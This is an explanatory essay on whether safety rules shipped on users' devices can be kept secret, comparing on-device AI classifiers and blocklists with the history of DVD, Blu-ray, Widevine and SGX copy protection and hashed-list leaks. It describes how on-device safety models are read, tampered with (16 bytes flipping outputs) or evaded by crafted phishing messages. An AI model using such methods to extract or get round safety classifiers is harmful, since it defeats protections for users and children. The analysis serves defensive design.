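# Keeping safety rules secret when they ship on users' devices

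## What safety rules on a device are, and who wants to read them

A safety rule is any stored instruction, list, pattern, threshold or classifier that decides what a product blocks, blurs or refuses. A classifier is a model trained to sort inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. A company that runs its product on its own servers can keep the rules there too, and outsiders see only the results. But phones, laptops and browsers now run a good deal of AI themselves, and many of the rules have moved onto them. These rules are client-side, meaning the user's device stores and runs them. AI companies therefore face a question that makers of copy protection, web filters and antivirus software have faced for decades, which is whether a vendor can give every customer a copy of a rule and still keep its contents secret.

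When someone sends a nude photo to a child's iPhone in Messages, Apple's Communication Safety feature blurs it before the child can look, shows a warning and offers options such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the sender. If the parents have set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 can't open the picture without it. A classifier on the phone detects the nudity. Apple doesn't receive the photo, and doesn't learn that the phone found anything unless the child reports the sender. Since iOS 27, the feature has also covered gore and violence. Apple offers adults a similar warning, which they can turn on themselves. Google's messaging app also detects and blurs nude images on the device, through a system service called SafetyCore.

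Britain may soon require rules like this. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons in September 2026 that the government would make companies such as Apple and Google stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets, according to MacDailyNews' *UK to force Apple, Google to block nude images on kids’ devices* (2026). To stop a child from taking such a picture, a company would probably need a rule on the phone itself.

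### The life of a rule

A safety rule starts as someone's decision about what counts as harmful. Apple works from a taxonomy of sensitive content, which had 6 categories and 58 subcategories when the company published *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). It includes slurs, controversial topics and stereotypes. Engineers then turn such a taxonomy into something a machine can apply. They may train a classifier on labelled examples, write a list of words, or draft instructions for a language model.

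The vendor packages the result, often in a compact compiled form, and ships it. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) surveys the machine-learning models inside Apple's operating systems and describes three routes onto a device. Some models come with the operating system and change only when it does. Others come in separate packages, so Apple can distribute different variants without changing the system. The device downloads a third group on demand. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for Android developers, describes a system service that downloads the company's small language model, updates it and runs safety filters around it.

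Lists are easy to update and can be updated often. Google's Safe Browsing service gives browsers a list of dangerous web addresses to check against. According to Google's *Local Database*, the browser regularly requests the changes since its last update, removes the entries Google has dropped and adds the new ones. It then compares the result with a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and downloads the whole list again if the two don't match. A large model is slower to change, so Apple also keeps what it calls an overrides list. Engineers may add terms related to a newly found problem to this list while they work on the problem for a later version of the model. A slur on the list might bring up a warning in the writing tools, or stop the phone from drawing a custom emoji.

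To use a rule, the device loads it into memory in a form its processor can use. If the rule was encrypted in storage, the device must by then have decrypted at least the part in use. Apple's devices verify a seal over the system files when they start up, but they don't check each model file again before using it, as Agyemang and colleagues point out.

The device then applies the rule, and with a language model it tends to do so twice. A guardrail is the part of an AI product that applies safety rules to what goes into a model or comes out of it. Apple's guardrails check the input first and the output afterwards, so a request that passes the first check can still fail the second. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, describes this arrangement and how apps should respond when a guardrail blocks something. The app receives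 an error. If the user is waiting for an answer, the app should explain that it can't process the request, or suggest an alternative. If the user didn't ask for anything, the app can ignore the error without telling them. When the app does explain, the user learns something about the rule.

### What a reader of each form would learn

Products usually combine several forms of rule. Microsoft, for example, advises developers of AI features for Windows to use classifiers, blocklists of terms or patterns, and standing instructions to the model. Some of these forms reveal much more than others to someone who reads them.

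Anyone who opens a word list can see what the vendor blocks and, from what is missing, what the vendor forgot. A pattern, which covers a family of similar strings, takes a little more skill to read but is no more private. A reader of the overrides list would learn which words set off a warning and also where the current model is weak, because the entries make up for flaws the engineers haven't fixed yet.

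Plain-language instructions are sentences that the vendor or app developer writes for the model to follow. In an example from Apple's talk, the developer of a diary app tells the model to respond to gloomy entries in an empathetic and wholesome way. Apple trains its model to put such instructions ahead of whatever the user types, though the speaker conceded that they are "not bulletproof". Reading them therefore reveals more about what the developer wanted than about what the model will do.

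A hashed list stores a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, easy to compute and hard to reverse except by guessing the data. Safe Browsing mostly stores only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. Google's *Local List Mode* describes how the browser checks an address against these fragments and requests the full hashes from Google's server only when one matches. Someone who opens the local list sees what look like random numbers. They can test a guess, but 4 bytes allow only about 4.3 billion values, so unrelated addresses sometimes share a fragment, and a match doesn't prove that the guessed address is on the list.

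Thresholds are the numbers that turn a score into a decision. The content filter that Microsoft supplies for AI features on Windows rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in material, and developers can set the maximum severity to allow. The default is "medium"; at "low", the filter returns only material rated 0 or 1. Microsoft publishes these details, but a threshold reveals little without the classifier that produces the ratings.

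The classifier's contents are its weights, long tables of numbers adjusted during training. A person reading them would learn almost nothing, because no line in the table stands for "nudity". But someone who holds the classifier has white-box access, which is the ability to read the rule or the model's internal numbers. This lets them run the classifier in private, as often as they like, and calculate how its score depends on each part of the input. Black-box access is weaker, because it only lets someone submit inputs and see the decisions. An ordinary user has black-box access to every rule on the phone that produces a visible result.

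### Why vendors put rules on devices

Rules are easier to keep secret on a server, but vendors put some on devices, mainly to protect users' privacy. In the case of the blurred photo, Apple would have to receive the pictures the family most wants to keep private if it checked the child's messages on its servers.

Google's guide for Android developers adds more ordinary reasons. On-device AI works without a network connection, avoids the delay of contacting a server (although a slow phone may lose some of the time saved), and costs less because the user's hardware does the computing. Apple (2025) advertises that developers who build apps on its on-device model pay nothing to run it. These are reasons to put the model on the device, but the rules have to be there too. If a phone in airplane mode could summarize a message but had to wait for a server to check the summary, most of the benefit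 would be lost.

### Three ways to fail

People tend to conflate three properties when they call a safety rule "secure", although any one of them can fail while the other two hold. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot learn what the rule contains. Integrity means outsiders cannot change the rule or switch it off. Robustness means the rule still works against someone who is trying to get past it.

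The survey of Apple's models illustrates confidentiality well. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and bundles, mostly from system software that Apple distributes publicly. In 368 of them, they found readable learned numbers, with no encryption that their analysis could detect. Many of these models have nothing to do with safety, such as those that predict battery charging or rank search results, but the example still applies to safety models. Someone can read a copy of a model without changing anything on anyone's phone or fooling the model.

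Integrity can fail in a much more ordinary way when a child finds out the Screen Time passcode and turns off Communication Safety in the settings. The child learns nothing about how the classifier recognizes nudity, and the classifier would work as well as before if a parent turned it back on. The same researchers demonstrated a more technical attack on a virtual test device whose protections they had already disabled. They changed 16 bytes in a model that predicts the user's interactions, which flipped its output on 7 of 8 test inputs.

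The models that sort text messages on an iPhone are an example of weak robustness. The researchers wrote ten phishing messages by hand, and the models labelled eight or nine of them "transactional", a category for routine business messages. A person can write a plausible phishing message without access to the model's numbers and without altering anything on the phone. The sample is small, and the study did not record whether the messages would have reached the inbox, so the result shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

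Losing confidentiality may reduce robustness somewhat, because someone who can read a classifier can look for its mistakes in private. But hiding a classifier that makes bad mistakes doesn't fix them.

### Why Kerckhoffs's principle fits badly

Security engineers commonly warn against relying on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Users then have only one small item to keep secret, and they can replace it if it leaks.

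This works well for integrity. Apple signs its system software and can let everyone know how the signature check works, because forging a signature requires a private key that Apple doesn't need to put on the phone.

The principle doesn't carry over easily to confidentiality, because the rule itself is what the vendor wants to hide. A blocklist makes a very poor key, even if we treat the software that applies it as the system. It is far easier to guess, since slurs come from a vocabulary that speakers of the language already know, while a 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 equally likely values. After a leak, a vendor can replace a key with another random number, but it can't replace the slurs, because those are the words it wants to block. The list also has to sit on the device of the person it is meant to be hidden from, whereas a cipher's key stays with the people who are supposed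 to read the message.

Designers can still use the principle to ask how much worse off users would be if a rule became public. Sometimes the vendor thinks they would not be much worse off. Microsoft, for example, does not count it as a vulnerability when someone extracts a service's system prompt, the standing instructions that its model receives.

### Who wants to read the rules

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) lists the parties around an AI feature in an operating system: the user, other people who share the device, third-party apps, people who write the content that an assistant reads, parents or employers who administer the device, and auditors. The paper is about the privacy of users' data, but its caution that a result for one level of access does not carry over to a stronger one also applies to the secrecy of rules. A rule that an ordinary app cannot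 read may be readable by somebody with full control of the phone. Four kinds of reader matter most here.

The device's owner has a copy of the rule and unlimited time to study it. Some owners want to get around it. Others just want to know why the device refused something harmless, and app developers are often in this position. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer on iOS 27 complained that the guardrail blocked a factual sporting name, and said they did not want to disable the model's safety behaviour. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple replied by asking developers for prompts that set off the guardrails by mistake. Apple can use these prompts to correct the rule without showing it to anyone. Reading the rule would give an owner an explanation, and perhaps a way to avoid the problem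 before the next update.

Someone who sends material to a device's owner, such as a spammer or a harasser, wants it to arrive unblocked. Agyemang and colleagues rank this remote sender as the least capable of their adversaries but the most important for features like spam filtering. The sender never touches the recipient's phone and doesn't see whether it blurred a picture, but can buy the same phone. In the cases the researchers compared, Apple had shipped the same bytes to different products, and all 22 iPadOS models in one file format were identical to their iPhone counterparts. So the sender can study a private copy and test material on it before sending anything.

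A competitor would want to read the rules to save money. Apple uses guardrail models for particular languages and has native speakers refine the adversarial testing in each region where it offers the features. A company that copied the finished classifier would benefit from that work without paying for it. A word list is worth less to a competitor, though it shows which risks another vendor has run into.

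Finally, an auditor is an outsider who examines the rules for errors, bias or overreach, with or without the vendor's permission. On Chung and Badhe's scale for privacy controls, a control that a vendor asserts but nobody can inspect is rated "nominal" at best, one step above absent. An auditor of safety rules has reason to be as strict, particularly about overblocking, which is blocking material outside the rule's stated purpose. Black-box access is enough to find individual mistakes, and a single wrongly blocked page or name can be good evidence. But if a vendor says that its list contains only slurs, no number of test inputs can fully confirm it, so the auditor will want to see the list.

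## Encryption, obfuscation and trusted hardware: the record of copy protection

A vendor that wants to hide a rule from a phone's owner will probably think of encryption first. Encryption works very well when two people want to keep a message from a third. Copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), uses it to restrict the recipient, a customer who must be able to watch a film but not copy it. Film studios and technology companies have worked on this problem since the 1990s, with a lot of money at stake, so their record is good evidence of how long a secret lasts on hardware that somebody else owns.

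### Why the key ends up on the device

A vendor can encrypt a list of blocked words before shipping it, so that anyone who copies the file sees only unreadable data. But the phone has to compare each message with the words on the list. With ordinary file encryption, it must first decrypt the list and hold the readable words in memory. (Cryptographers have special ways to compute on data that stays encrypted.) For at least as long as the comparison takes, both the key and the readable list are on hardware that the user controls.

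The vendor can choose where the key comes from, but this gives limited protection. If the phone stores the key, the phone's owner has it. If a server sends the key each time, the phone still holds it during the comparison, and the rule no longer works offline. If the vendor encrypts the key with a second key, the second key has to be stored somewhere too.

Encryption hides a rule from people who have the file but not a running device. If Apple had encrypted the model files that Agyemang and colleagues read, the researchers would have had to obtain the key or study a phone while it ran. But encryption alone doesn't stop an owner who can inspect the phone's memory, so vendors add two more layers. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand, which makes the key difficult to find. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a chip that runs code and holds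 keys out of reach of the rest of the device, so the owner can't easily read the key.

### The DVD, 1997 to 1999

The studios adopted the DVD's Content Scramble System in 1996 and began selling discs in early 1997. According to a Stanford student project, each disc carried 400 copies of the key to its contents, each encrypted with a different player key. A player used its own key to decrypt one copy. The computer scientist David Touretzky (2001) explained in a court declaration that hardware players kept their key in a chip, while software players had it embedded "in an obscured fashion" in the program. Hundreds of manufacturers held licences with strict security terms.

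The protection lasted about two and a half years. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player, worked out the algorithm and keys, and wrote a program that removed the encryption. In the studios' lawsuit, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Kaplan found that within months hundreds of websites were offering the program. The studios' expert downloaded it in seconds and used it to decrypt a shop-bought film in under an hour.

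The Stanford project blames one licensee, Xing, which had failed to encrypt its player key as the licence required. The studios stopped using Xing's key on new discs, so players that relied on it could not play new films. The studios also sent letters to website operators, sued in January 2000 and won under US anti-circumvention law. But during the case, the defendants' list of other sites offering the program grew to nearly five hundred.

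Dropping the key could not have saved the system. By 8 November 1999, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) had shown that the cipher was too weak for the player keys to matter much. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (1999) criticized the short 40-bit key and the algorithm, but treated them as only part of the problem. He thought the break should surprise nobody, least of all the entertainment industry.

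### Why one break serves everyone

Very few DVD owners could have found a player key, but the rest could download the result. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), four Microsoft engineers, including Biddle and England, built a general argument on this. They assumed that some fraction of users, possibly experts, will get past any copy protection on a widely distributed film or song, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast networks connect them. A protection system therefore has to stop practically everyone, since a single unprotected copy can supply all the others. *DarkNet* (2002), a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

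This is demanding. In a hypothetical case where one phone owner in ten million has both the skill and the wish to extract a rule and publish it, there would be about ten such people among a hundred million owners, and making extraction ten times rarer would still leave about one.

Biddle and colleagues set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, because their holders don't usually hand them out to millions of anonymous people. A phone maker distributes a safety rule the way a studio distributes a film, even if the company that wrote the rule may think of it as an industrial secret. The rule may be protected by lower demand. Nearly everyone with a DVD player can enjoy a copied film, but a copied classifier is useful mainly to people who want to defeat it, examine it or sell a similar product.

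### AACS and what revocation can repair

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) succeeded the DVD system and protected HD DVD and Blu-ray high-definition discs. It used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, which corrected the old system's most embarrassing fault. Its designers also expected breaks and planned how to recover from them, as Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* pointed out. AACS had a proper revocation system, which could make leaked keys useless on new discs.

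Every AACS player holds secret device keys. It uses them to calculate a processing key, uses that to unlock the title key stored on the disc, and decrypts the film with the title key. Someone who learns a title key can decrypt one film, while someone who learns a player's device keys can decrypt every film the player can play. When the central authority finds out that device keys have leaked, disc makers change how they encrypt new discs so that those keys no longer work on them. AACS allows each player to have its own set of device keys, so in principle the authority can cut off a single cracked player without affecting any others.

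AACS discs went on sale in spring 2006. By the end of that year people had begun to crack individual discs, and in January 2007 they started publishing title keys online. In February 2007 a member of an internet forum extracted a processing key from a player program. The key apparently opened every disc then on the market. Processing keys should not have been so powerful, but Princeton CITP attributed this one's reach to a quirk in how disc makers had chosen them.

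The authority could have blacklisted the affected programs immediately. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explains that this would have stopped law-abiding customers' players from playing new discs. In April the authority announced that the makers of some software players were reissuing them. The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the leak. Much of the delay arose because the licence entitled player manufacturers to ninety days' notice.

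On 17 May, five days before the release, a company in Antigua that sells copying software updated its product to handle the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) infers that the company had extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the other compromised keys. The authority could identify the player and revoke that key too, but only after another ninety days, and the company could have more keys in reserve.

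The designers had a way to identify a leaked key even when its holder kept it secret. Suppose someone runs a website that uses a hidden set of device keys to unlock discs for other people. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, the authority can submit a fake disc header that only about half of all players could open. Whether the site can open it shows which half includes the player the keys came from, and the authority repeats the test on the remaining suspects. In the simplest case, about thirty tests would pick out one player from a billion. The method is harder to use if the site holds several sets of keys or gives false answers, and it does not work if the site's owner serves only friends.

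The authority is sometimes better off not revoking a key, even after identifying it. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) considers an attacker who keeps a player's device keys private, to avoid having them revoked, and publishes only a few title keys each week. If the authority revokes the device keys, the attacker has no more reason to hide them and can publish them, which would let others decrypt every disc already sold. If it does nothing, the attacker keeps releasing a few films at a time. An attacker who understands this tradeoff can release films just slowly enough that the authority tolerates it.

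So revocation can protect future discs from a key the authority knows about. It can't take back copies people have already made, or relock old discs, because nobody can change the data pressed into them.

A vendor of safety rules could revoke a key faster than the disc industry did, since it can send new files to connected phones without waiting for a factory. However, it would gain less, because a new blocklist mostly repeats words that have already leaked, whereas a new film is worth protecting even if everyone has copied the old ones.

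### Obfuscated code

The software players that leaked AACS keys had tried to hide them, as DVD players had before. An obfuscated program might scatter a key through its instructions or mix it with other calculations, so that someone reading the program never finds it in one recognizable piece. Theorists have proved that no general method can hide everything about every program, but a vendor may be satisfied if extracting the key takes long enough.

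Streaming services provide a more recent test. Many use Widevine, a protection system that Google acquired in 2010 and that runs on Android phones and in most major browsers. It has three security levels. At the highest, L1, trusted hardware handles both the decryption and the video. At the lowest, L3, ordinary software handles both and relies on obfuscation to protect its keys.

The earliest public claim to have broken L3 recorded in *Looney Tunes* (2021), a study of music streaming, came from the security researcher David Buchanan in January 2019, about five years after the release of the first Android version that supports the current Widevine system. A security company, Fidus, then reported that it had decrypted an episode of a Netflix series. To prevent misuse, neither published a working tool. A piracy group also claimed to have broken L3 and to be using the break to copy films from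 Netflix and Amazon. Five years is longer than the two and a half that the DVD's protection lasted, but the figure doesn't account for breaks that were kept secret, and the piracy group had no reason to announce when it started.

The industry had limited its losses in advance by restricting which devices receive high-quality video. According to *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022), devices at the software-only level receive video below high definition, and only devices at the hardware level receive high-definition and ultra-high-definition video. Phones without trusted hardware get the software-only level, as do some phones whose owners have tampered with them. The studios thus treat obfuscation as good enough for copies whose loss would harm them less. A vendor of safety rules could similarly ship a crude rule to every phone and its most revealing rule only to phones with trusted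 hardware, but children with cheap phones would then get worse protection.

These breaks all happened because an obfuscated program still has to run on an ordinary processor, which must carry out the real calculation however confusing the code looks. An owner who controls the computer can watch the program run, for months if necessary. The vendor can rearrange the code in the next release, which undoes some of the attackers' work, and for some products that delay is worth paying for. But rearranging the code doesn't help once an owner has recovered a rule, because they no longer need the program.

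### Trusted hardware and attestation

Trusted hardware is the most serious answer to the key-on-the-device problem, because it leaves the key on the device but tries to put it out of the owner's reach. Intel's version for PCs, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area whose contents the rest of the computer, including the operating system, can't read or change. The program's maker has to trust Intel and its chip, but not the computer's owner.

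The program's maker also needs to know that a distant computer has such an enclave and isn't running software that imitates one. The computer proves this through a procedure called attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave, and a special enclave supplied by Intel signs a report containing that hash with a private key. The maker sends the report to Intel's server, which checks the signature and indicates whether the machine has a known, unrepaired flaw. If the maker is satisfied, it sends the secret to the enclave. A vendor could deliver a safety rule in the same way, sending it only to phones that pass the check.

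The film industry built the protection of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs around Intel's trusted hardware, SGX, and combined it with encryption and a secret specification. The licensing body had published the specification of the first version of AACS. For the second version, it required manufacturers to sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to the abstract of the CCC talk *Full AACSess*. Playing the discs on a PC required an Intel processor with SGX and one particular program, CyberLink's PowerDVD.

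In 2022, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues extracted the disc keys on a computer with a publicly known flaw that its owner could have patched, as they describe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX. They also recovered the key used to prove that the computer's enclaves were genuine, after which CyberLink's key service could not distinguish their imitation from a real enclave. They then wrote the first public description of the secret specification.

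CyberLink could identify unpatched computers through attestation and refuse to serve them, but it accepted them. Repairing SGX usually requires an update to the computer's BIOS, the basic software that starts the machine, and many people never install one. The researchers tracked six serious flaws across six motherboard makers and found that it took about 52 days after a flaw became public for the makers to offer an update for half of their products. Owners then often had to install the update by hand. On their website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers conclude that CyberLink had to choose between trusting outdated machines and limiting its product to a few customers.

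The same team found a similar weakness in the Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions and had a market value of about $150 million. Every computer running the network held the same master key in its enclave, so one vulnerable computer could expose all users' transactions. The flaw became public on 9 August 2022, and the network stopped admitting new machines on 4 October, soon after the researchers reported the problem. Intel had not yet begun to reject machines with the flaw because it gives manufacturers time to update them. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered by then might have been vulnerable. They could protect future transactions with a new master key, but could not be certain that nobody had copied the old one.

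A vendor that sends the same rule to every phone is in much the same position as this network. It can give each phone a different key, but every key decrypts the same rule, so the rule's secrecy depends on the least secure phone the vendor still accepts. Refusing old phones would be especially awkward for a safety feature, since the children who use them need protection too.

By the time the researchers published these results, Intel had already dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, reported that the discs would not play on the newer machines, and Intel confirms this on its support pages. CyberLink, quoted by The FPS Review, advised customers to keep an older processor and to consider not updating the operating system and Intel's drivers, in case the update removed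 SGX.

Phones may do better, because their makers control more of the hardware and can send updates directly. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) explains that at Widevine's highest level, the phone checks the protected components, including those that handle the video, each time it starts. But the maker of each phone's main chip supplies the component that manages the keys, so there are many versions to get right. Van Schaik and colleagues also cite attacks on nearly every kind of trusted hardware, including Arm's TrustZone, which many phones use. Such attacks generally take more skill than inspecting an app's memory. Trusted hardware probably keeps out nearly all owners, but the DVD's history shows that this helps little once someone who gets in publishes what they found.

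### The banknote detector

One hidden rule that has attracted much less attention stops some scanners, printers and imaging programs from processing pictures of banknotes. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group of central banks, is responsible for the technology. It supplies the detector to software makers as a sealed component, so they can build it into a product without learning how it recognizes a note.

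The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) grew out of a study that central banks set up in the early 1990s, when they were worried about colour copiers and scanners. It introduced its Counterfeit Deterrence System in 2004. Currency News reports that the system's central component is a digital watermark from Digimarc, embedded in the artwork of the notes. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) quotes a US Federal Reserve statement that the central banks were asking the computer industry to help. Several leading manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. By December 2022 the central banks had renewed their agreement with Digimarc until the end of 2029, and CBCDG now has 36 members.

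Outsiders have learned some of what the banks didn't announce. In 2002 the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed that a colour copier was reacting to a pattern of small rings on the ten-euro note. Banknotes had carried the pattern since about 1996. But much of the newer system has remained undisclosed for more than twenty years, far longer than any of the film industry's systems did.

The detector's workings may have stayed out of public view because few people have reason to expose them, rather than because it is better engineered. Hardly anyone wants to copy a banknote, and most people who run into the detector are probably designers or teachers who can find another picture. A hobbyist who took it apart would gain very little, whereas one who took apart a DVD player got to watch films on an unsupported computer. Counterfeiters do have a motive, but they also have good reason to keep what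 they learn secret, so the public silence doesn't prove that none of them has succeeded. Adoption is also voluntary, so some products lack the detector, which makes it less worthwhile to study.

The banks also don't depend on the detector alone. Someone with a perfect scan of a note still needs to imitate the paper, the raised ink and the security thread, and then get the result past a cashier. Someone who decrypts a film already has the finished product. The group reports that counterfeiting remains low overall, but with so many other safeguards, nobody can say how much the hidden detector contributes.

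The banks were open about the detector's existence and purpose but hid how it works. CBCDG states that the system doesn't track users and that independent testers have confirmed it doesn't affect privacy. This may have given researchers one less reason to take it apart, since they would otherwise be suspicious of a secret component that checks what people scan.

Safety rules on phones fall somewhere between banknotes and films. A phishing filter faces determined scammers who make money by getting past it. A nudity filter on children's phones will annoy many teenagers, some of whom have the skill and time to attack it. Other safeguards may back up either rule, such as a bank that questions a strange payment or a parent who checks the phone, but they are less dependable than a banknote's paper and ink.

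### A film has to be shown

Unlike a vendor of safety rules, a film studio must eventually show the customer what it is protecting, in full and at a quality worth paying for. Widevine's hardware level extends protection to the processing of the video for this reason, but someone can still point a camera at the screen.

Users need to see the result of a safety rule, such as a blurred photo or a refusal, but not the word list or classifier that produced it. If trusted hardware worked perfectly, it could take in a message, apply the rule and return only "allow" or "block", without leaving a copy of the rule that the owner could read anywhere on the phone. Even perfect hardware could not hide a film this way, because the viewer has to see it.

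The record of copy protection is therefore somewhat too pessimistic a forecast for rules in trusted hardware. It seems about right for rules that depend on a stored key or obfuscated code, where the readable rule sits in ordinary memory. But even perfect hardware has to return a result, and the phone's owner can test as many messages as they like.

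## Hashed lists and matching that hides the list

A vendor that ships a hashed list doesn't have to hide a key, because nobody needs to decrypt the list. When the user is about to open something, the device hashes that item in the same way and looks for the result among the stored hashes. A match means the item is on the list. The check works offline, and the device never holds the readable list.

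Changing a single character changes the whole hash, so this method finds only exact matches. Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* describes how a browser allows for this when it checks a web address against Google's Safe Browsing list. The browser shortens the address in several ways, for instance to the domain alone or to the domain and one folder, and hashes each version. This lets Google list a whole site or only part of it.

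### Why some entries are easy to guess

A person can test whether a hashed list includes a domain they suspect is on it, or test every domain they can find if they have no suspicions.

If an entry comes from a set of N plausible candidates, a guesser needs at most N attempts to find it. The hash therefore gives the entry at most log2 N bits of protection, where each extra bit doubles the work. A longer hash doesn't raise this limit. The real protection is usually lower, because some candidates are more likely than others and a guesser can try those first.

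Web domains do badly by this measure. One public collection from 2012 and 2013 contained about 107 million of them, or just under 27 bits. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second would get through the collection in about a tenth of a second. The same computer would need about 10^22 years to try every possible random string of 128 bits. A hashed domain and a hashed random string look equally meaningless to someone who opens the file.

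Hashing hides words even less well. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by fourteen computer security experts, mentions that Europol scans text for some 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang, in several languages. If someone hashed that list, a guesser could try a million words from dictionaries and slang glossaries, a search space of only 20 bits.

A long list is no harder to attack than a short one, because the guesser can hash each candidate once and compare it with every entry. Vendors can make guessing somewhat harder by using a slower hash function. One that is a thousand times slower adds about ten bits of work per guess, but it also slows down every legitimate check. Mixing different random data into each entry would force the guesser to attack the entries one at a time, but the device would have to compute a separate hash for every entry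 each time the user opened a page. Mixing a secret key into the hashes would stop the guessing, but the device needs that key to do its own checks, so the vendor would again have to hide a key on the device.

### The German blocklist

Germany's Federal Review Board for Media Harmful to Minors (BPjM) kept an index of material it considered unsuitable for children. It published the titles of films, games and recordings in a magazine that any major library stocked. It withheld the web addresses but sent them in hashed form to software and hardware companies every month, according to Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014). Search engines used the list to remove results, and some home routers used it to block pages.

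An anonymous person copied the hashes from a router, recovered the addresses and published them. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker* (2014), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, they said that extracting the list and understanding its format took two evenings. Gathering domain names to test was spread over several months but did not take many hours in total. Estimates of the list's size range from nearly 3,000 addresses to about 3,700. According to *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015), 99% of the addresses were recovered.

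The authorities tried to get the list taken down. The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media, a related regulator, threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for making child pornography accessible, and the site removed its link. The commission then wrote to Neocities, the American company that hosted the list. *BPjM-Leak* (2014), also on netzpolitik.org, reported that the letter said every address was illegal under German law and that the list included child sexual abuse material. Neocities' founder, Kyle Drake, consulted lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who couldn't be sure whether American law allowed him to host it. He and the leaker agreed to remove the addresses for the time being and leave the description of the weakness online. Drake told Motherboard that the list then spread to many other sites.

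Critics cared more about what the list contained. The leaker's analysis, which Techdirt quotes, found the objectionable content still present on only 50 to 60% of the domains. About a tenth of the domains were no longer registered. Some entries had typos that kept them from matching the page the agency meant to block, and others blocked sites that had changed hands years earlier. Drake complained that the owners of wrongly listed sites had no way to appeal. The leaker blamed the list's poor quality on secrecy, since outsiders couldn't check the entries.

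According to Drake, the official reason for secrecy was that publishing the list would give people a concentrated directory of the sites the agency wanted to keep them from seeing. The worry was reasonable, and the leak did create such a directory. But hashing was a poor way to prevent it, because the agency had given every owner of a suitable router the material to build one. The module remained available after the leak, and the router maker LANCOM Systems was still offering it in 2026, particularly to schools, according to its product page, *BPjM module*.

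### Why Google's list was harder to recover

Gerbet and colleagues tried the same approach on Safe Browsing and on a similar service from the Russian search company Yandex. They collected nearly four million addresses from public lists of malicious and unwanted sites and added the 107 million domain names. The domain names matched 56% of Yandex's pornography list and 20% of Google's malware list, but only 2.5% of Google's phishing list.

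Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high, because unrelated names sometimes share a four-byte fragment. If the researchers counted matches on these fragments alone, as their description suggests, 107 million names would match about 2.5% of any list by chance, which would account for nearly everything they found in the phishing list.

The difference is mostly in how long an entry stays useful. Pornography sites tend to keep their names for years, so a guesser has time to collect candidates. Phishing attacks often last only minutes or tens of minutes, according to Educated Guesswork. A collection of domain names from 2013 was little help in guessing the phishing sites of 2015. A list of slurs would be much closer to the German case, because the candidates hardly change from year to year.

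Google also has little reason to mind if somebody recovers its list. Educated Guesswork treats it as acceptable for a browser to learn what Safe Browsing contains. Safe Browsing uses short hashes to save space and to limit what Google learns about people's browsing. If browsers sent complete hashes, Google could identify most of the addresses by hashing the ones it already knew, much as the leaker did with the German list.

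Hashing can also make it hard to tell whether an entry means anything. Gerbet and colleagues found that 99% of the fragments on Yandex's phishing list had no matching full hash on the company's server. They suggested that the cause could be an error, tampering, or decoys meant to mislead people trying to recover the list, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

### Perceptual hashes and NeuralHash

An ordinary hash is of little use for matching photos, because resizing a picture or saving it again changes the file and therefore the hash. Perceptual hashes describe how an image looks, so slightly altered copies still match. Internet companies use them to find known images of child sexual abuse. Organizations legally allowed to keep these images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, compute the hashes. The companies compare them with hashes of users'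 uploads, so they don't have to store the known images themselves.

Perceptual hashes can detect only pictures that closely resemble one on the list, whereas a classifier can detect new pictures of the kind it was trained on. But a classifier on the device may expose more than perceptual hashes would. Abelson and colleagues warn that an adversary might copy the model or even extract some of its training data.

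Photos are much harder to guess than domains. Nobody can write down all the plausible photos and hash them, so a stranger who opens the list learns very little. But the people such a list is meant to catch already have some of the pictures. If their phone held a readable list of hashes, they could check their collection against it to see which images weren't listed.

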